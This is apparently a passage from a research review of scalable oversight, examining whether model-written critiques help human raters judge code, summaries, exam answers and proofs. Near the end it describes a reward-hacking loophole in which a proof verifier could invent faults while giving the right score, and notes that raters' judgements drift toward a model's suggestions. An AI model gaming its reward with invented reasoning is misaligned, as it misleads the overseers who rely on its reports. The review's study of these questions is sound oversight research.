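| Summaries | 78.4% | 86.0% | 7.6 |
| Question answering | 82.0% | 94.2% | 12.2 |
| Mathematics | 69.8% | 76.2% | 6.4 |
| Code | 73.1% | 78.3% | 5.2 |

Code gained least, including on several tests scored against answer keys rather than by GPT-4. After training, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 71.0% on school mathematics problems and from 59.4% to 67.7% on a broad multiple-choice exam, but only from 39.3% to 41.1% on a set of basic programming problems. So the method can work well outside code, at least when a model uses the critiques. One possible reason for the small gain on code is that the revising models could recognize what was wrong but couldn't write a working fix, which a rater wouldn't need to do.

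Yu and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of training the critic on the judge model's choices between pairs of critiques. For Llama 3 8B, this made the critic worse, lowering its overall critique utility from 75.8% to 72.9%. The method helped with some other base models, but never as much as rewarding critiques for their results. CriticGPT also learned from comparisons between critiques, but usually of code with a planted bug, and general answers seldom come with a known error to check critiques against.

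Yu and colleagues then had human evaluators compare the trained critic's critiques with the untrained critic's, along with the resulting revised answers. They used 200 answers, 40 for each task, from CriticEval and CriticBench, two 2024 collections for testing critics on different kinds of task. The table shows how often the evaluators preferred each side, leaving out ties.

| Task | Critiques: trained vs untrained | Revised answers: trained vs untrained |
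|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 20 vs 8 | 22 vs 9 |
| Summaries | 24 vs 6 | 23 vs 10 |
| Question answering | 17 vs 9 | 15 vs 17 |
| Mathematics | 19 vs 7 | 22 vs 6 |
| Code | 16 vs 4 | 16 vs 11 |

People mostly agreed that the critic had improved. On question answering, however, they preferred the new critiques but saw no improvement in the revised answers, even though GPT-4 had found the largest gain on this task. There were only 40 answers, with a split of 15 to 17, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, and a weak model (Llama 2 7B) wrote all the revisions that people saw. Even so, I wouldn't expect anyone to have predicted this result from GPT-4's scores.

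In dialogue, too, preferences for critiques differed from preferences for the resulting answers. Evaluators preferred the trained critic's critiques to those of the much larger Llama 3 70B by 32 to 3, but preferred the resulting answers by only 16 to 11.

### Why a better machine score may not help a rater

A model revising an answer needs less from a critique than a rater does, because any prompt to try again may help it. In tests by Yu and colleagues, revisions earned most of their GPT-4 preference score without a separate critic. The score was 72.6% when models revised their own answers, 75.8% with critiques from the untrained Llama 3 8B, and 84.3% with critiques from the trained version.

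A model can revise its answers well even when its critic often misjudges them. Xi and colleagues had a model answer TheoremQA questions, and it got 21.6% right at first. After revision, it got 29.8% right with critiques from a critic trained only to imitate examples, or 30.4% with critiques from their best critic. The imitating critic had correctly judged only 24% of the original answers, compared with 51% for the best critic.

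Neither accuracy is good, because a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right 78% of the time. Doubling the accuracy of the verdicts made almost no difference to the revised answers, but it could make a large difference to a rater, whose job is to decide whether the original answer was right.

Conversely, a critic's verdicts can improve without its critiques leading to much better revisions. In an early experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a critic on examples of critiques with correct verdicts. Its verdicts on competition mathematics went from 51.8% correct to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague. A rater who checked the reasoning might therefore reject a correct verdict, but a rater who didn't would have to take the verdict on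 trust. If the test answers were wrong as often as the model's answers usually were, calling every answer wrong would have scored about 86%, which is higher than the trained critic's score.

Mistaken critiques also harm models and human raters differently. If a model leaves its answer unchanged after a false alarm, its score doesn't suffer. A rater has to spend time checking the false alarm, and may mark down a good answer because of it. Some experiments do measure part of this harm. Xie and colleagues, for example, counted how often revision broke a working program. On the hard competition problems, this happened in 0.85% of all cases with CTRL's critiques and 1.82% with an untrained critic's. But how readily a model changes its program is a poor guide to how easily a critique would mislead a person.

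Scoring is a further problem on open-ended tasks. Xi and colleagues trained a critic for news summaries using a reward model to score the revised summaries, then evaluated the critic with the same reward model. The average score was 20.81 with the trained critic, 19.94 with an untrained one and 19.69 with none. The critic had learned to raise this reward model's scores, but Xi and colleagues didn't ask people whether the summaries were better, or whether the critiques would help anyone choose between two summaries.

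## Summaries: more flaws found, but little help in choosing the better one

In 2022, two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques help raters find flaws in a summary, and whether they help raters choose the better of two summaries. Raters with critiques found many more flaws, which became the paper's main result. Model-written critiques gave no clear help with choosing, and the paper covers that experiment in a few lines of an appendix.

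The texts were short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles (mostly news), and each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one story, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last words reveal that he is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The model's summary described a medieval kingdom. The critique of this summary was that it should mention the video game, which a rater can confirm by reading to the end. A flaw in prose can therefore be as easy to check as a bug, at least when the text contains the answer.

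OpenAI trained the critic to imitate about 15,000 contractor-written critiques of such summaries, along with critiques from related tasks. It did not use a reward model or reinforcement learning. The same model also wrote summaries, estimated whether a summary had flaws, and predicted whether a person would find a critique helpful.

### Finding flaws in one summary

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those in the training data, so that assistance could make more of a difference. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six raters worked on each question, two per summary, one with critiques and one without.

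The raters had to list every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Raters with assistance saw up to eight critiques, sorted by how helpful the model predicted each would be. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: rater found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
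| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries: rater reported at least one flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Raters missed 73% of the planted flaws without help and 55% with critiques, a reduction of about a quarter (18/73). Each percentage has a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 18-point gain runs from about 4 to 32 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

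The contractor who wrote each misleading summary decided which critiques of it were valid. Assisted raters submitted more critiques, and about the same share were valid, so both valid and invalid critiques increased. The averages imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Most of the additional critiques were minor or pointed out omissions, although raters also reported more major and critical flaws. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier trial, they reported 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, and took about six minutes in each case. As in the code studies, raters' reports depended heavily on how much the critic offered them.

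Critiques lowered the raters' scores from 5.6 to 4.9, but we can't tell whether the lower scores were more accurate, because no one knew what score each summary deserved. Saunders and colleagues list this lack of ground truth first among their limitations, and warn that raters may have trusted the summaries too much or made mistakes.

The critic was also trained by the same pool of contractors it was helping. It could point a rater to the kinds of flaw that others usually notice, but it was unlikely to raise one that none of them would have thought of.

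OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that judging a summary isn't difficult and takes people only about ten minutes. Critiques can add little on an easy task, so gains might be larger on harder ones. But Saunders and colleagues caution that a positive result on an easy task might not hold on a hard one, where raters would also find the critiques harder to check.

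### Choosing between two summaries

The project had begun with comparisons, which are closer to what raters do when they produce training data. There was no answer key, so Saunders and colleagues used the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the standard and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it.

Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the small improvements from model-written critiques were within the noise. Assistance made comparisons faster, but measuring any effect on accuracy took much more labelling than counting flaws, and the team dropped the experiment. The paper gives no figures for the experiment. OpenAI's later test on competition programs, which unlike the summaries had an answer key, also found no significant gain.

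A rough calculation shows why the experiment was so demanding. Raters agreed with one another on about 75% of comparisons between answers. Suppose that every pair has a better summary, that each rater identifies it with probability $q$, and that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.75, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.85.$$

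An unassisted rater would choose wrongly on about 15 pairs in 100. If critiques removed a quarter of those mistakes, accuracy would rise from about 85% to 89%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require roughly 1,300 comparisons with critiques and 1,300 without, plus five more judgements of every pair to set the standard. About 110 summaries per condition would be enough to detect the rise from 27% to 45% in planted flaws found. The null result on comparisons is therefore consistent with either a useful gain or none.

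The five-rater standard may also have hidden some of the benefit. A majority vote can correct one rater's mistakes, but not those that most raters share. If each rater has a 27% chance of noticing the decisive flaw in a summary, at least three of five will notice it only about 13% of the time. A rater who notices it because of a critique may disagree with the panel and count as wrong.

However, critiques written by people improved the raters' choices against the same standard, so the test could detect some kinds of help. The most likely explanation is that the model's critiques were worse. When raters in Saunders and colleagues' study judged critiques one at a time, they found the human-written ones helpful substantially more often. A current model would probably write much better critiques than the 2022 model, so the experiment is worth repeating.

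### Why more flaws need not mean a better choice

If critiques lower a rater's opinion of both summaries by 0.7 points, the rater's preference stays the same. To improve that preference, the critic has to reveal more about the worse summary than about the better one.

Critiques make it hard to choose the better summary because every summary leaves things out, so a critic can always object to an omission. One answer in the paper's random samples reads, in full, "The story is about a world with an eighth day." The critic suggested adding that not everyone lives in all eight days and mentioning a group called the Transitioners. A rater marked both suggestions as helpful, but a competing summary that included these details would have omitted others.

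A list of true critiques can also mislead raters if it leaves out a severe flaw. Saunders and colleagues had contractors grade flaws as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before, so the grades can be counted as 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. Suppose summary A contains one major factual error and four minor omissions, totaling 8 points, and summary B contains five minor omissions, totaling 5. B is better. If the critic lists all nine omissions but misses the factual error, A appears to have 4 points against it and B has 5. A rater who relies on the list will choose A, whereas a rater who noticed no flaws would choose B about half the time.

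The 2022 critic did raise trivial flaws. In another random sample, all five of its critiques of a summary about human rights concerned the spelling of "principals". A rater accepted three of them as helpful. Raters agreed on which of two critiques was better around 75% of the time, about as often as they agreed on which of two answers was better. This weakens the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers, although ranking two critiques is harder than checking whether one is true.

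The critic could instead compare the two answers directly, but this is harder for models. In *CriticEval* (2024), a test of models as critics, critiques comparing two answers averaged 4.58 for quality, against 4.89 for critiques of a single answer. The researchers attribute the difference to the need to analyze both answers accurately.

### Recognising a bad answer without explaining it

A critic may also have information about an answer that its critiques don't give the rater. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this in pairs where the same contractor had written one summary honestly and the other to mislead, so the better one was known. They had the model try to pick the honest summary in two ways, without human raters. It was right more often when it used its estimate of whether each summary had a flaw than when it used the predicted helpfulness of its best critique of each. Sampling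 more critiques improved the second method, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the first. The researchers suggest that the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over severe flaws.

They call the difference between recognising that an answer is bad and explaining why the discriminator–critique gap. They measured it by comparing two ways of selecting answers:

1. The model writes two answers to a question.
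2. For the discriminator score, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer it rates as less likely to have one.
3. For the critique score, the model writes one critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe criticism.
4. People judge the quality of the answers that each method kept.

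The gap is positive if the discriminator keeps better answers. The paper measures quality partly by how often the kept answer beats one picked at random from the two. Even perfect selection scores only 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, and that tie counts as half a win.

The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same across models of different capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise, but they also got better at recognising bad summaries. Showing a person eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved the selection but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

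Results varied across artificial tasks for which a program could check every answer and critique. The gap was also positive for a logic puzzle that requires assigning true or false to variables so that every condition holds. It was negative, meaning that selection by critique did better, for six-digit addition and for multiple-choice questions about a passage.

The gap can be negative because when the model guesses at a flaw and is wrong, the checker discards its critique, while nobody corrects the discriminator. OpenAI's later work on code also found that critics could succeed where discriminators failed. Critics found the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where a model trained to detect tampered programs was most confidently wrong.

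A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their discriminator might have learned that summaries in a particular contractor's writing style often contain flaws. This would help it predict quality without identifying a flaw that a rater could check.

### Later studies of people judging summaries

The closest later test of critiques on summaries also found that they helped people find flaws but did little to improve their verdicts. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) asked freelancers whether each of 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit was faithful to its story. Three freelancers checked every sentence without help. Three others first read a list of possible errors written by GPT-4, responded to each item, and then judged the summary as a whole.

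GPT-4's list helped the freelancers catch errors that are obvious once someone points them out. In one summary, the same man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story one man rejects her and his husband insults her. Only the freelancers with the list caught this.

The list also misled the freelancers. Another summary described a character named Hope as a victim of a curse. GPT-4 flagged this as wrong because the curse was aimed at her father, and the freelancers agreed, although the story makes clear that Hope suffers from it too. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the suggestions strongly influenced raters.

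The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct the number of correct verdicts:

| Result | Without GPT-4's list | With GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries caught, out of 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Good summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 96 | 71 | 71 |

With the list, the freelancers missed 10 flawed summaries instead of 25, a 60% reduction. But they also rejected 15 good summaries, so the total number of wrong verdicts didn't change.

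This comparison is unfair to the assisted group. To set the standard, Subbiah and colleagues assumed that the unassisted freelancers were right about every summary they rejected, but reviewed the assisted group's rejections and overturned the mistaken ones. The method therefore guaranteed the unassisted group's zero in the table. The groups also followed different procedures, and checking sentence by sentence may prevent false alarms.

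Unassisted raters can report errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short summaries of longer descriptions, and experts who reviewed a sample found no error in slightly more than half of the marked passages. The researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. A critic that pointed to the relevant source sentence might prevent such mistakes.

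Some studies report that AI assistance makes raters more consistent. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) highlighted the source sentences most relevant to each claim and showed raters a model's verdict with its reason. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on meeting summaries reached 0.65, compared with 0.40 among language experts in an earlier dataset. But people who read the same verdict may agree because they all follow it, so Lee and colleagues made a fifth of the tasks attention checks with known answers to catch raters who accepted the model's verdicts uncritically.

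That influence can also be strong in other kinds of rating. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), raters scored a conversational reply, saw the problems GPT-4 had found in it, and could then change their score. Their scores moved towards GPT-4's, which also brought them closer to one another. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) found that raters agreed much more when a model had already marked possible errors, and attributes this partly to them all seeing the same marks.

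*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested labels suggested by a model, rather than critiques, with 410 people on subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. The model scored much higher when graded against these assisted labels than against labels from unassisted people. A reward model trained on assisted labels would learn the assisting model's preferences as well as the raters'.

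Human studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support the 2022 result, but they test different kinds of help. In *ExCritique* (2026), people using an interactive tool found more problematic model-written explanations than people using a simpler tool, even in a short session. This fits the finding that assistance can help people spot more flaws, although the tool relied on visual displays and the texts weren't summaries.

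*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) did measure whether people judged summaries correctly. Its tool splits a summary into claims, links each claim to passages from the sources, and gives a model's verdict on whether the passages support it. People checked summaries more accurately and efficiently with a guided layout of this material than with a conventional linear display. The comparison shows that presentation matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a list of flaws. In the 2022 experiments, Saunders and colleagues found that adding supporting quotes to critiques saved raters a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting matching words saved almost as much time.

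Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in a broader pair of experiments. They told people that a model was usually but not always right, then tested several simple ways of helping them judge its answers. None had an overall advantage, though in one experiment, arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

People may also trust a text less without editing it more. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with model-written answers about scientific papers. A display that matched each claim with evidence lowered their trust in the answers more than ordinary citations did, but they edited the text about as much in both conditions. *PaperTrail* attributes this partly to time pressure and a slow, complicated interface, which kept the researchers from using the evidence properly.

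## Exam questions: the same raters on mathematics and reading

The studies of code and summaries used different raters, procedures and measures, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the subject. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had the same group of people follow the same procedure on several subjects. All the questions were multiple choice, so the researchers could mark every answer against a key.

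The 32 annotators had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering, and most had worked full-time labelling data. Most had scored about 100 out of 150 in mathematics at school. The researchers gave them 64 questions from each of five Chinese exams: school mathematics, Chinese reading, English reading, a civil service exam that mixes logic, language and arithmetic, and puzzles about figures. The annotators found the English questions hard, because few had passed that exam.

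### What "critique" means in this experiment

The procedure builds up in levels, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each level.

1. Two people answer the question separately and write out their reasoning.
2. Another person reads both answers, compares them, and gives an answer of their own with reasons. This is a critique. The person may side with one answer, with both or with neither.
3. Someone else reads the two answers and two such critiques, then gives their own answer. This is a critique of critiques.

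In one published example, people had to pick which of four options does not show the value of handing down traditional crafts. One person chose farm tools. Another chose medical pottery, because in the passage pottery is only for everyday household use. A critic checked the passage, confirmed the mismatch and sided with the second person.

At Level 2, the reader has two answers to compare but no list of their flaws, so this is not yet critique assistance. Level 3 comes closer, but each critique includes the critic's choice of answer, which lets a reader follow that choice without weighing the reasons.

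### People judging other people's answers

The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers at each level. The last two give the results of majority votes that took about as much work as one critique of critiques.

| Exam | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
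| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |

Accuracy rose at every level in every subject. When people read two answers before giving their own, they made 48% fewer mistakes in mathematics, 25% fewer in Chinese reading and 18% fewer in English reading. Adding two critiques cut the remaining mistakes by 46% in mathematics, 27% in Chinese and 7% in English.

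So the method carried over from mathematics to prose, but with a smaller benefit. One likely reason is that a reader can check a line of algebra, while two interpretations of a passage can both seem reasonable. Someone who doesn't know a word in an English passage may also be unable to tell which of two explanations of it is right.

The difference between subjects is approximate, since the exams also differed in difficulty and each question is worth 1.6 percentage points. The last step in English reading equals fewer than two extra correct answers. For a score of 84% on 64 questions, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way.

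### The equal-effort comparison

A critique of critiques uses the work of five people: two who answer, two who write critiques, and one who reads everything. Five people could instead answer the question independently and take the most common answer, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the levels with votes that took the same total effort, counting each answer or critique as one unit of work.

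In mathematics, accuracy was 24.3 points higher with a critique of critiques than with one answer. Voting among answers gave 15.5 of those points, leaving 8.8. The same subtraction leaves 4.7 of 12.8 points in Chinese reading, 5.1 of 11.8 in English reading, only about 2 of 16 on the civil service exam, and only about 1.5 of 15 on the puzzles. Most of the improvement in every subject could therefore have come from asking more people.

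The remaining results still favour reading critiques over voting, and it is fair to count all the steps as taking equal effort. In mathematics, the whole chain took an average of about 74 minutes per question, compared with 73 for five separate answers. In Chinese reading, it took 74 minutes compared with 89, because people needed only about ten minutes to judge the critiques.

The benefit of the second layer is much less certain. A critique of critiques gained four points over a vote among critiques in mathematics, one to three points on the civil service exam and the puzzles, and almost nothing in either kind of reading. For prose, putting the extra effort into judging critiques seems to have worked no better or worse than putting it into writing another one.

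Wen and colleagues also used a baseline they call naive voting, which only counts the answers given at all the earlier levels. People beat it easily, by 90.6% to 81.3% in mathematics, which shows that they did more than tally earlier answers. But naive voting is a weak baseline. It gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques, and it did worse than a single critique in all five subjects.

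The researchers conclude that judging a critique is easier than writing one. They note that confidence generally rose from level to level, while the time needed mostly held steady or fell. The results fit that claim, but there is a simpler possible explanation. At each level the reader has everything the previous reader had, plus two more opinions, so accuracy could rise even if the task were no easier.

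### People judging a model's answers

For a second experiment, the researchers chose questions on which a model did better than the annotators. These were the last and hardest multiple-choice questions from the mathematics exam, and reading questions from a test for university students of English. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a small one (7B) and a large one (72B), supplied the answers and critiques. The same annotators then judged them at each level.

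| Questions and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person with two model answers | And two model critiques | And two critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75 | 46.09 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75 | 63.28 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 |
| English, 7B | 34.38 | 52.34 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 |
| English, 72B | 34.38 | 65.62 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 |

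With two answers from the large model, people's scores rose from 43.75% to 68.75% in mathematics and from 34.38% to 67.19% in English. Anyone who copied one of the model's answers without reading it would have scored 63.28% in mathematics and 65.62% in English. Copying accounts for 78% of the gain in mathematics and 95% in English. People's own judgement added the rest, about 5.5 points in mathematics and 1.6 in English.

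A rater is useful only if they catch the model's mistakes. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 63% of the time will get 63% of the answers right without catching any mistakes.

In mathematics, the small model was barely better than the annotators, so copying it would have gained them only 2.3 points. The other 7.0 points came from combining its work with their own. In English, copying still accounts for about 72% of the gain, although the assisted annotators again scored 7.0 points above the model. People probably add most when the model is about as good as they are and makes different mistakes.

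All four margins are positive but small. If each set again had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, they range from 1 to 4.5 questions.

These figures also compare people who had read two answers with a model that had read none. The researchers therefore had each model read two of its own answers and choose again, as the annotators did. In mathematics, people were still 5.5 points more accurate than the small model and 7.0 points more accurate than the large one. In reading, they beat the large model by 1.6 points but lost to the small one by 2.3, because rereading its own answers had raised the small model's accuracy from 52.34% to 61.72%. By this comparison, people added some accuracy in mathematics and roughly none in reading.

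A vote among several model answers would be another useful comparison. Voting accounted for most of the gains when people judged other people's work, and generating five model answers costs far less than paying a person to spend 20 minutes comparing two.

### Which questions the researchers left out

Wen and colleagues dropped questions that the models always or never got right, because a critic has nothing to compare when the answers are identical. Dropping them suits a test of whether people can choose between answers, but it probably makes the margins larger than they would be in ordinary use.

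Suppose exactly one of the model's two answers is correct on 40 questions in 100. A reader who copies one of the two answers at random gets 20 of those 40 right. A reader who picks the correct answer 64% of the time gets between 25 and 26, a margin of about 5.5 points over the whole set. If the test has another 100 questions on which the model is always right or always wrong, and the reader accepts its answers there, the margin falls to less than three points even though the reader's skill is the same.

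The omitted questions also include the most worrying kind, where the model makes the same mistake every time, so the reader sees two matching wrong answers and has no sign of a problem. In debate, another way of helping people judge models, the two sides must defend opposing answers, but here both answers came from one model and could agree.

The researchers recorded what happened in such cases when models acted as the critics. Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 98.4% of the time when it read two correct answers and 55.5% when one was correct. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Another small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, did so 13.6% of the time. The researchers give no such breakdown for people, which would show how often a person can reject an answer that the model is sure of.

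These are old and fairly small models. A leading model in 2026 would get nearly all of these exam questions right, so repeating the study would require much harder questions. The annotators would then be further behind the model than they were here.

### Where another level stopped helping

When people judged other people's work, a third level of critique still raised accuracy, from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics and from 60.9% to 67.2% in English reading. The third level was also more accurate than equal-effort votes among the lower levels. It beat the best of those votes by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English, or roughly two questions in each.

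With model-written material, the third level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. In mathematics with the large model, accuracy fell from 70.31% to 65.62%, below what people had scored with the two answers alone. The exception was English with the large model, where the first set of critiques lowered accuracy by about three points and the next level raised it by nearly eight. With 64 questions, these changes may be mostly chance, and they give no reason to expect that adding levels will keep helping.

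This experiment's closest test of model-written critique assistance is the comparison between two answers alone and two answers with critiques. Adding critiques had effects of +3.1 and +1.6 points in mathematics and +7.8 and −3.1 in English, an average of 2.3. Human-written critiques averaged 4.6 in the first experiment. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the 2022 comparisons of summaries, where only the human-written critiques clearly helped.

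One explanation is that the models' critiques added little information. Comparing its two answers did not make the large model more accurate, so its critiques may mostly have repeated what the reader could already see.

### What the answer key leaves open

Wen and colleagues motivate their method with jobs such as business strategy and product design, where nobody can easily establish the right answer. They tested it on exams, which was the only way to measure accuracy, but exam questions are easier for the reader because they list the possible answers and guarantee that one is correct. Ruling out two options brings the reader much closer to the answer. A reader comparing two business plans has no such list, and the best plan may combine parts of both.

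The equal-effort comparison would also be harder to run. A majority vote can combine five people's answers when they all choose from the same four options, but not when each person writes a business plan. The researchers would have to ask people to vote on which plan is best, then find another way to check whether the majority was right.

Without an answer key, agreement between raters is an unreliable substitute for accuracy. As with summaries, it may rise only because everyone has read the same opinions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, measured agreement on an open-ended judging task, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters agreed with each other at only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies agreed at 0.60. Measuring only the models' agreement would have made the judgements seem far more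 reliable than the human ratings could support.

In the exam experiment, people who judged critiques could see the question and usually spent 10 to 16 minutes on it, about as long as others took to answer it from scratch. They could solve it themselves and notice a mistake that both critics had missed. This is much less practical for a long proof. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, required more than 500 hours of marking solutions step by step.

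*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgements on model-written critiques of AI agents' work, saves that labour by having people review only the runs in which a model reported an error. Reviewers can see the whole run and judge whether the model located the error and described it correctly. This measures the critics' precision and can expose false alarms. But nobody reviews the runs in which the models reported no errors, so any errors in those runs go uncounted.

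## Written proofs: critics that check the argument

An answer key covers only the final answer, which can be correct even when the argument is flawed. Finding those flaws requires reading the proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read the reasoning behind models' correct answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%.

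Checking a proof written in prose is partly like checking code and partly like checking an essay. Each step either follows from what came before or doesn't, so a critic can identify the step that fails and give a counterexample, much as CriticGPT could point to a line of code. But nobody can run a prose proof, and writers leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in. Whether an omission counts as a flaw depends on how much detail the proof should include. A flaw can also matter more than it would in an essay, because a single false step can invalidate a fifty-page proof.

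### A flawed proof and three critiques

One example is the claim that if $n$ is a whole number and $n^2$ is a multiple of 12, then $n$ is a multiple of 6.

1. Since 12 divides $n^2$, both 3 and 4 divide $n^2$.
2. Since 3 divides $n^2$, 3 divides $n$.
3. Since 4 divides $n^2$, 4 divides $n$.
4. So 12 divides $n$, and therefore 6 divides $n$.

A critic might make three comments:

- "Step 3 is false. If $n = 6$, then 4 divides 36 but doesn't divide 6."
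- "Step 2 should mention that 3 is a prime number."
- "The proof fails for $n = 0$, because division by zero is undefined."

The comment on step 3 is correct, and any rater can confirm it by multiplying. The comment about zero is wrong, because zero is a multiple of 6 ($0 = 6 \times 0$) and the proof never divides by $n$. A rater who half remembers a rule about zero might still accept that comment.

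The comment on step 2 is true, but most mathematicians would call it a nitpick. A teacher in a first course on number theory might reasonably deduct a mark, because the missing reason explains why step 2 is valid and step 3 is not. A prime number that divides $n^2$ must also divide $n$, but the same inference fails for 4, which isn't prime.

The error in step 3 matters more for some claims than for others. This claim is true, and one line repairs the proof. Since 2 is prime and divides $n^2$, it also divides $n$, which together with step 2 shows that 6 divides $n$. But the same four steps also seem to prove that 12 divides $n$, which is false when $n = 6$.

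Graders need a rule for such cases. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 mathematicians refereed model-written solutions to research problems. The organisers told referees who were unsure about a gap to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions, which counted as a pass. The proof above would pass under this rule. It would probably fail under the standard in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of competition proofs that mostly counted a proof as correct only if it had earned seven points out of seven.

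A critic therefore has to know which standard applies. For example, mathematicians routinely cite published theorems without proving them again, but the Chinese company DeepSeek instructs its proof critic to withhold full marks unless the solution also proves the cited result.

### How proof critics learned to give reasons

Early verifiers, models that check mathematics, scored a solution or a step without explaining the score. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, tried to improve them with written feedback. They had GPT-4 explain, step by step, why solutions were right or wrong. On its own, GPT-4 judged only 59.7% of steps correctly on a set of competition problems, so they told it which steps were correct and asked only for the reasons. They trained their verifier, MATH-Minos, on 30,000 of these explanations and then on ordinary right-or-wrong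 labels.

Training on explanations as well as labels made MATH-Minos up to two points more accurate at choosing among a model's solutions than a verifier trained only on labels. The problems had final answers, so this did not test the verifier on proofs. MATH-Minos also returned only a score, without a critique.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek's critic for whole proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians score a sample of the attempts. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, broadly sound proofs with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs scored 0. The critic had to write down the faults it found and then predict the score.

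Rewarding only the prediction left a loophole. The verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the fault, and still collect the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed it by training a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' assessments of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Leaving out a term that enforces the output format, the reward became

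$$\text{reward} = \bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr) \times q,$$

where $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $q$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. A correct score of 0 with an invented reason used to earn 1. If the meta-verifier gives the analysis a $q$ of 0, it now earns nothing.

Average $q$ rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. But the method does address a problem the earlier cases left open, since critics can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as an early version of RefCritic often did.

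DeepSeek later used the two models to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes several times on every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no reported fault, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to a human expert or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks found good agreement with experts, but give no figure.

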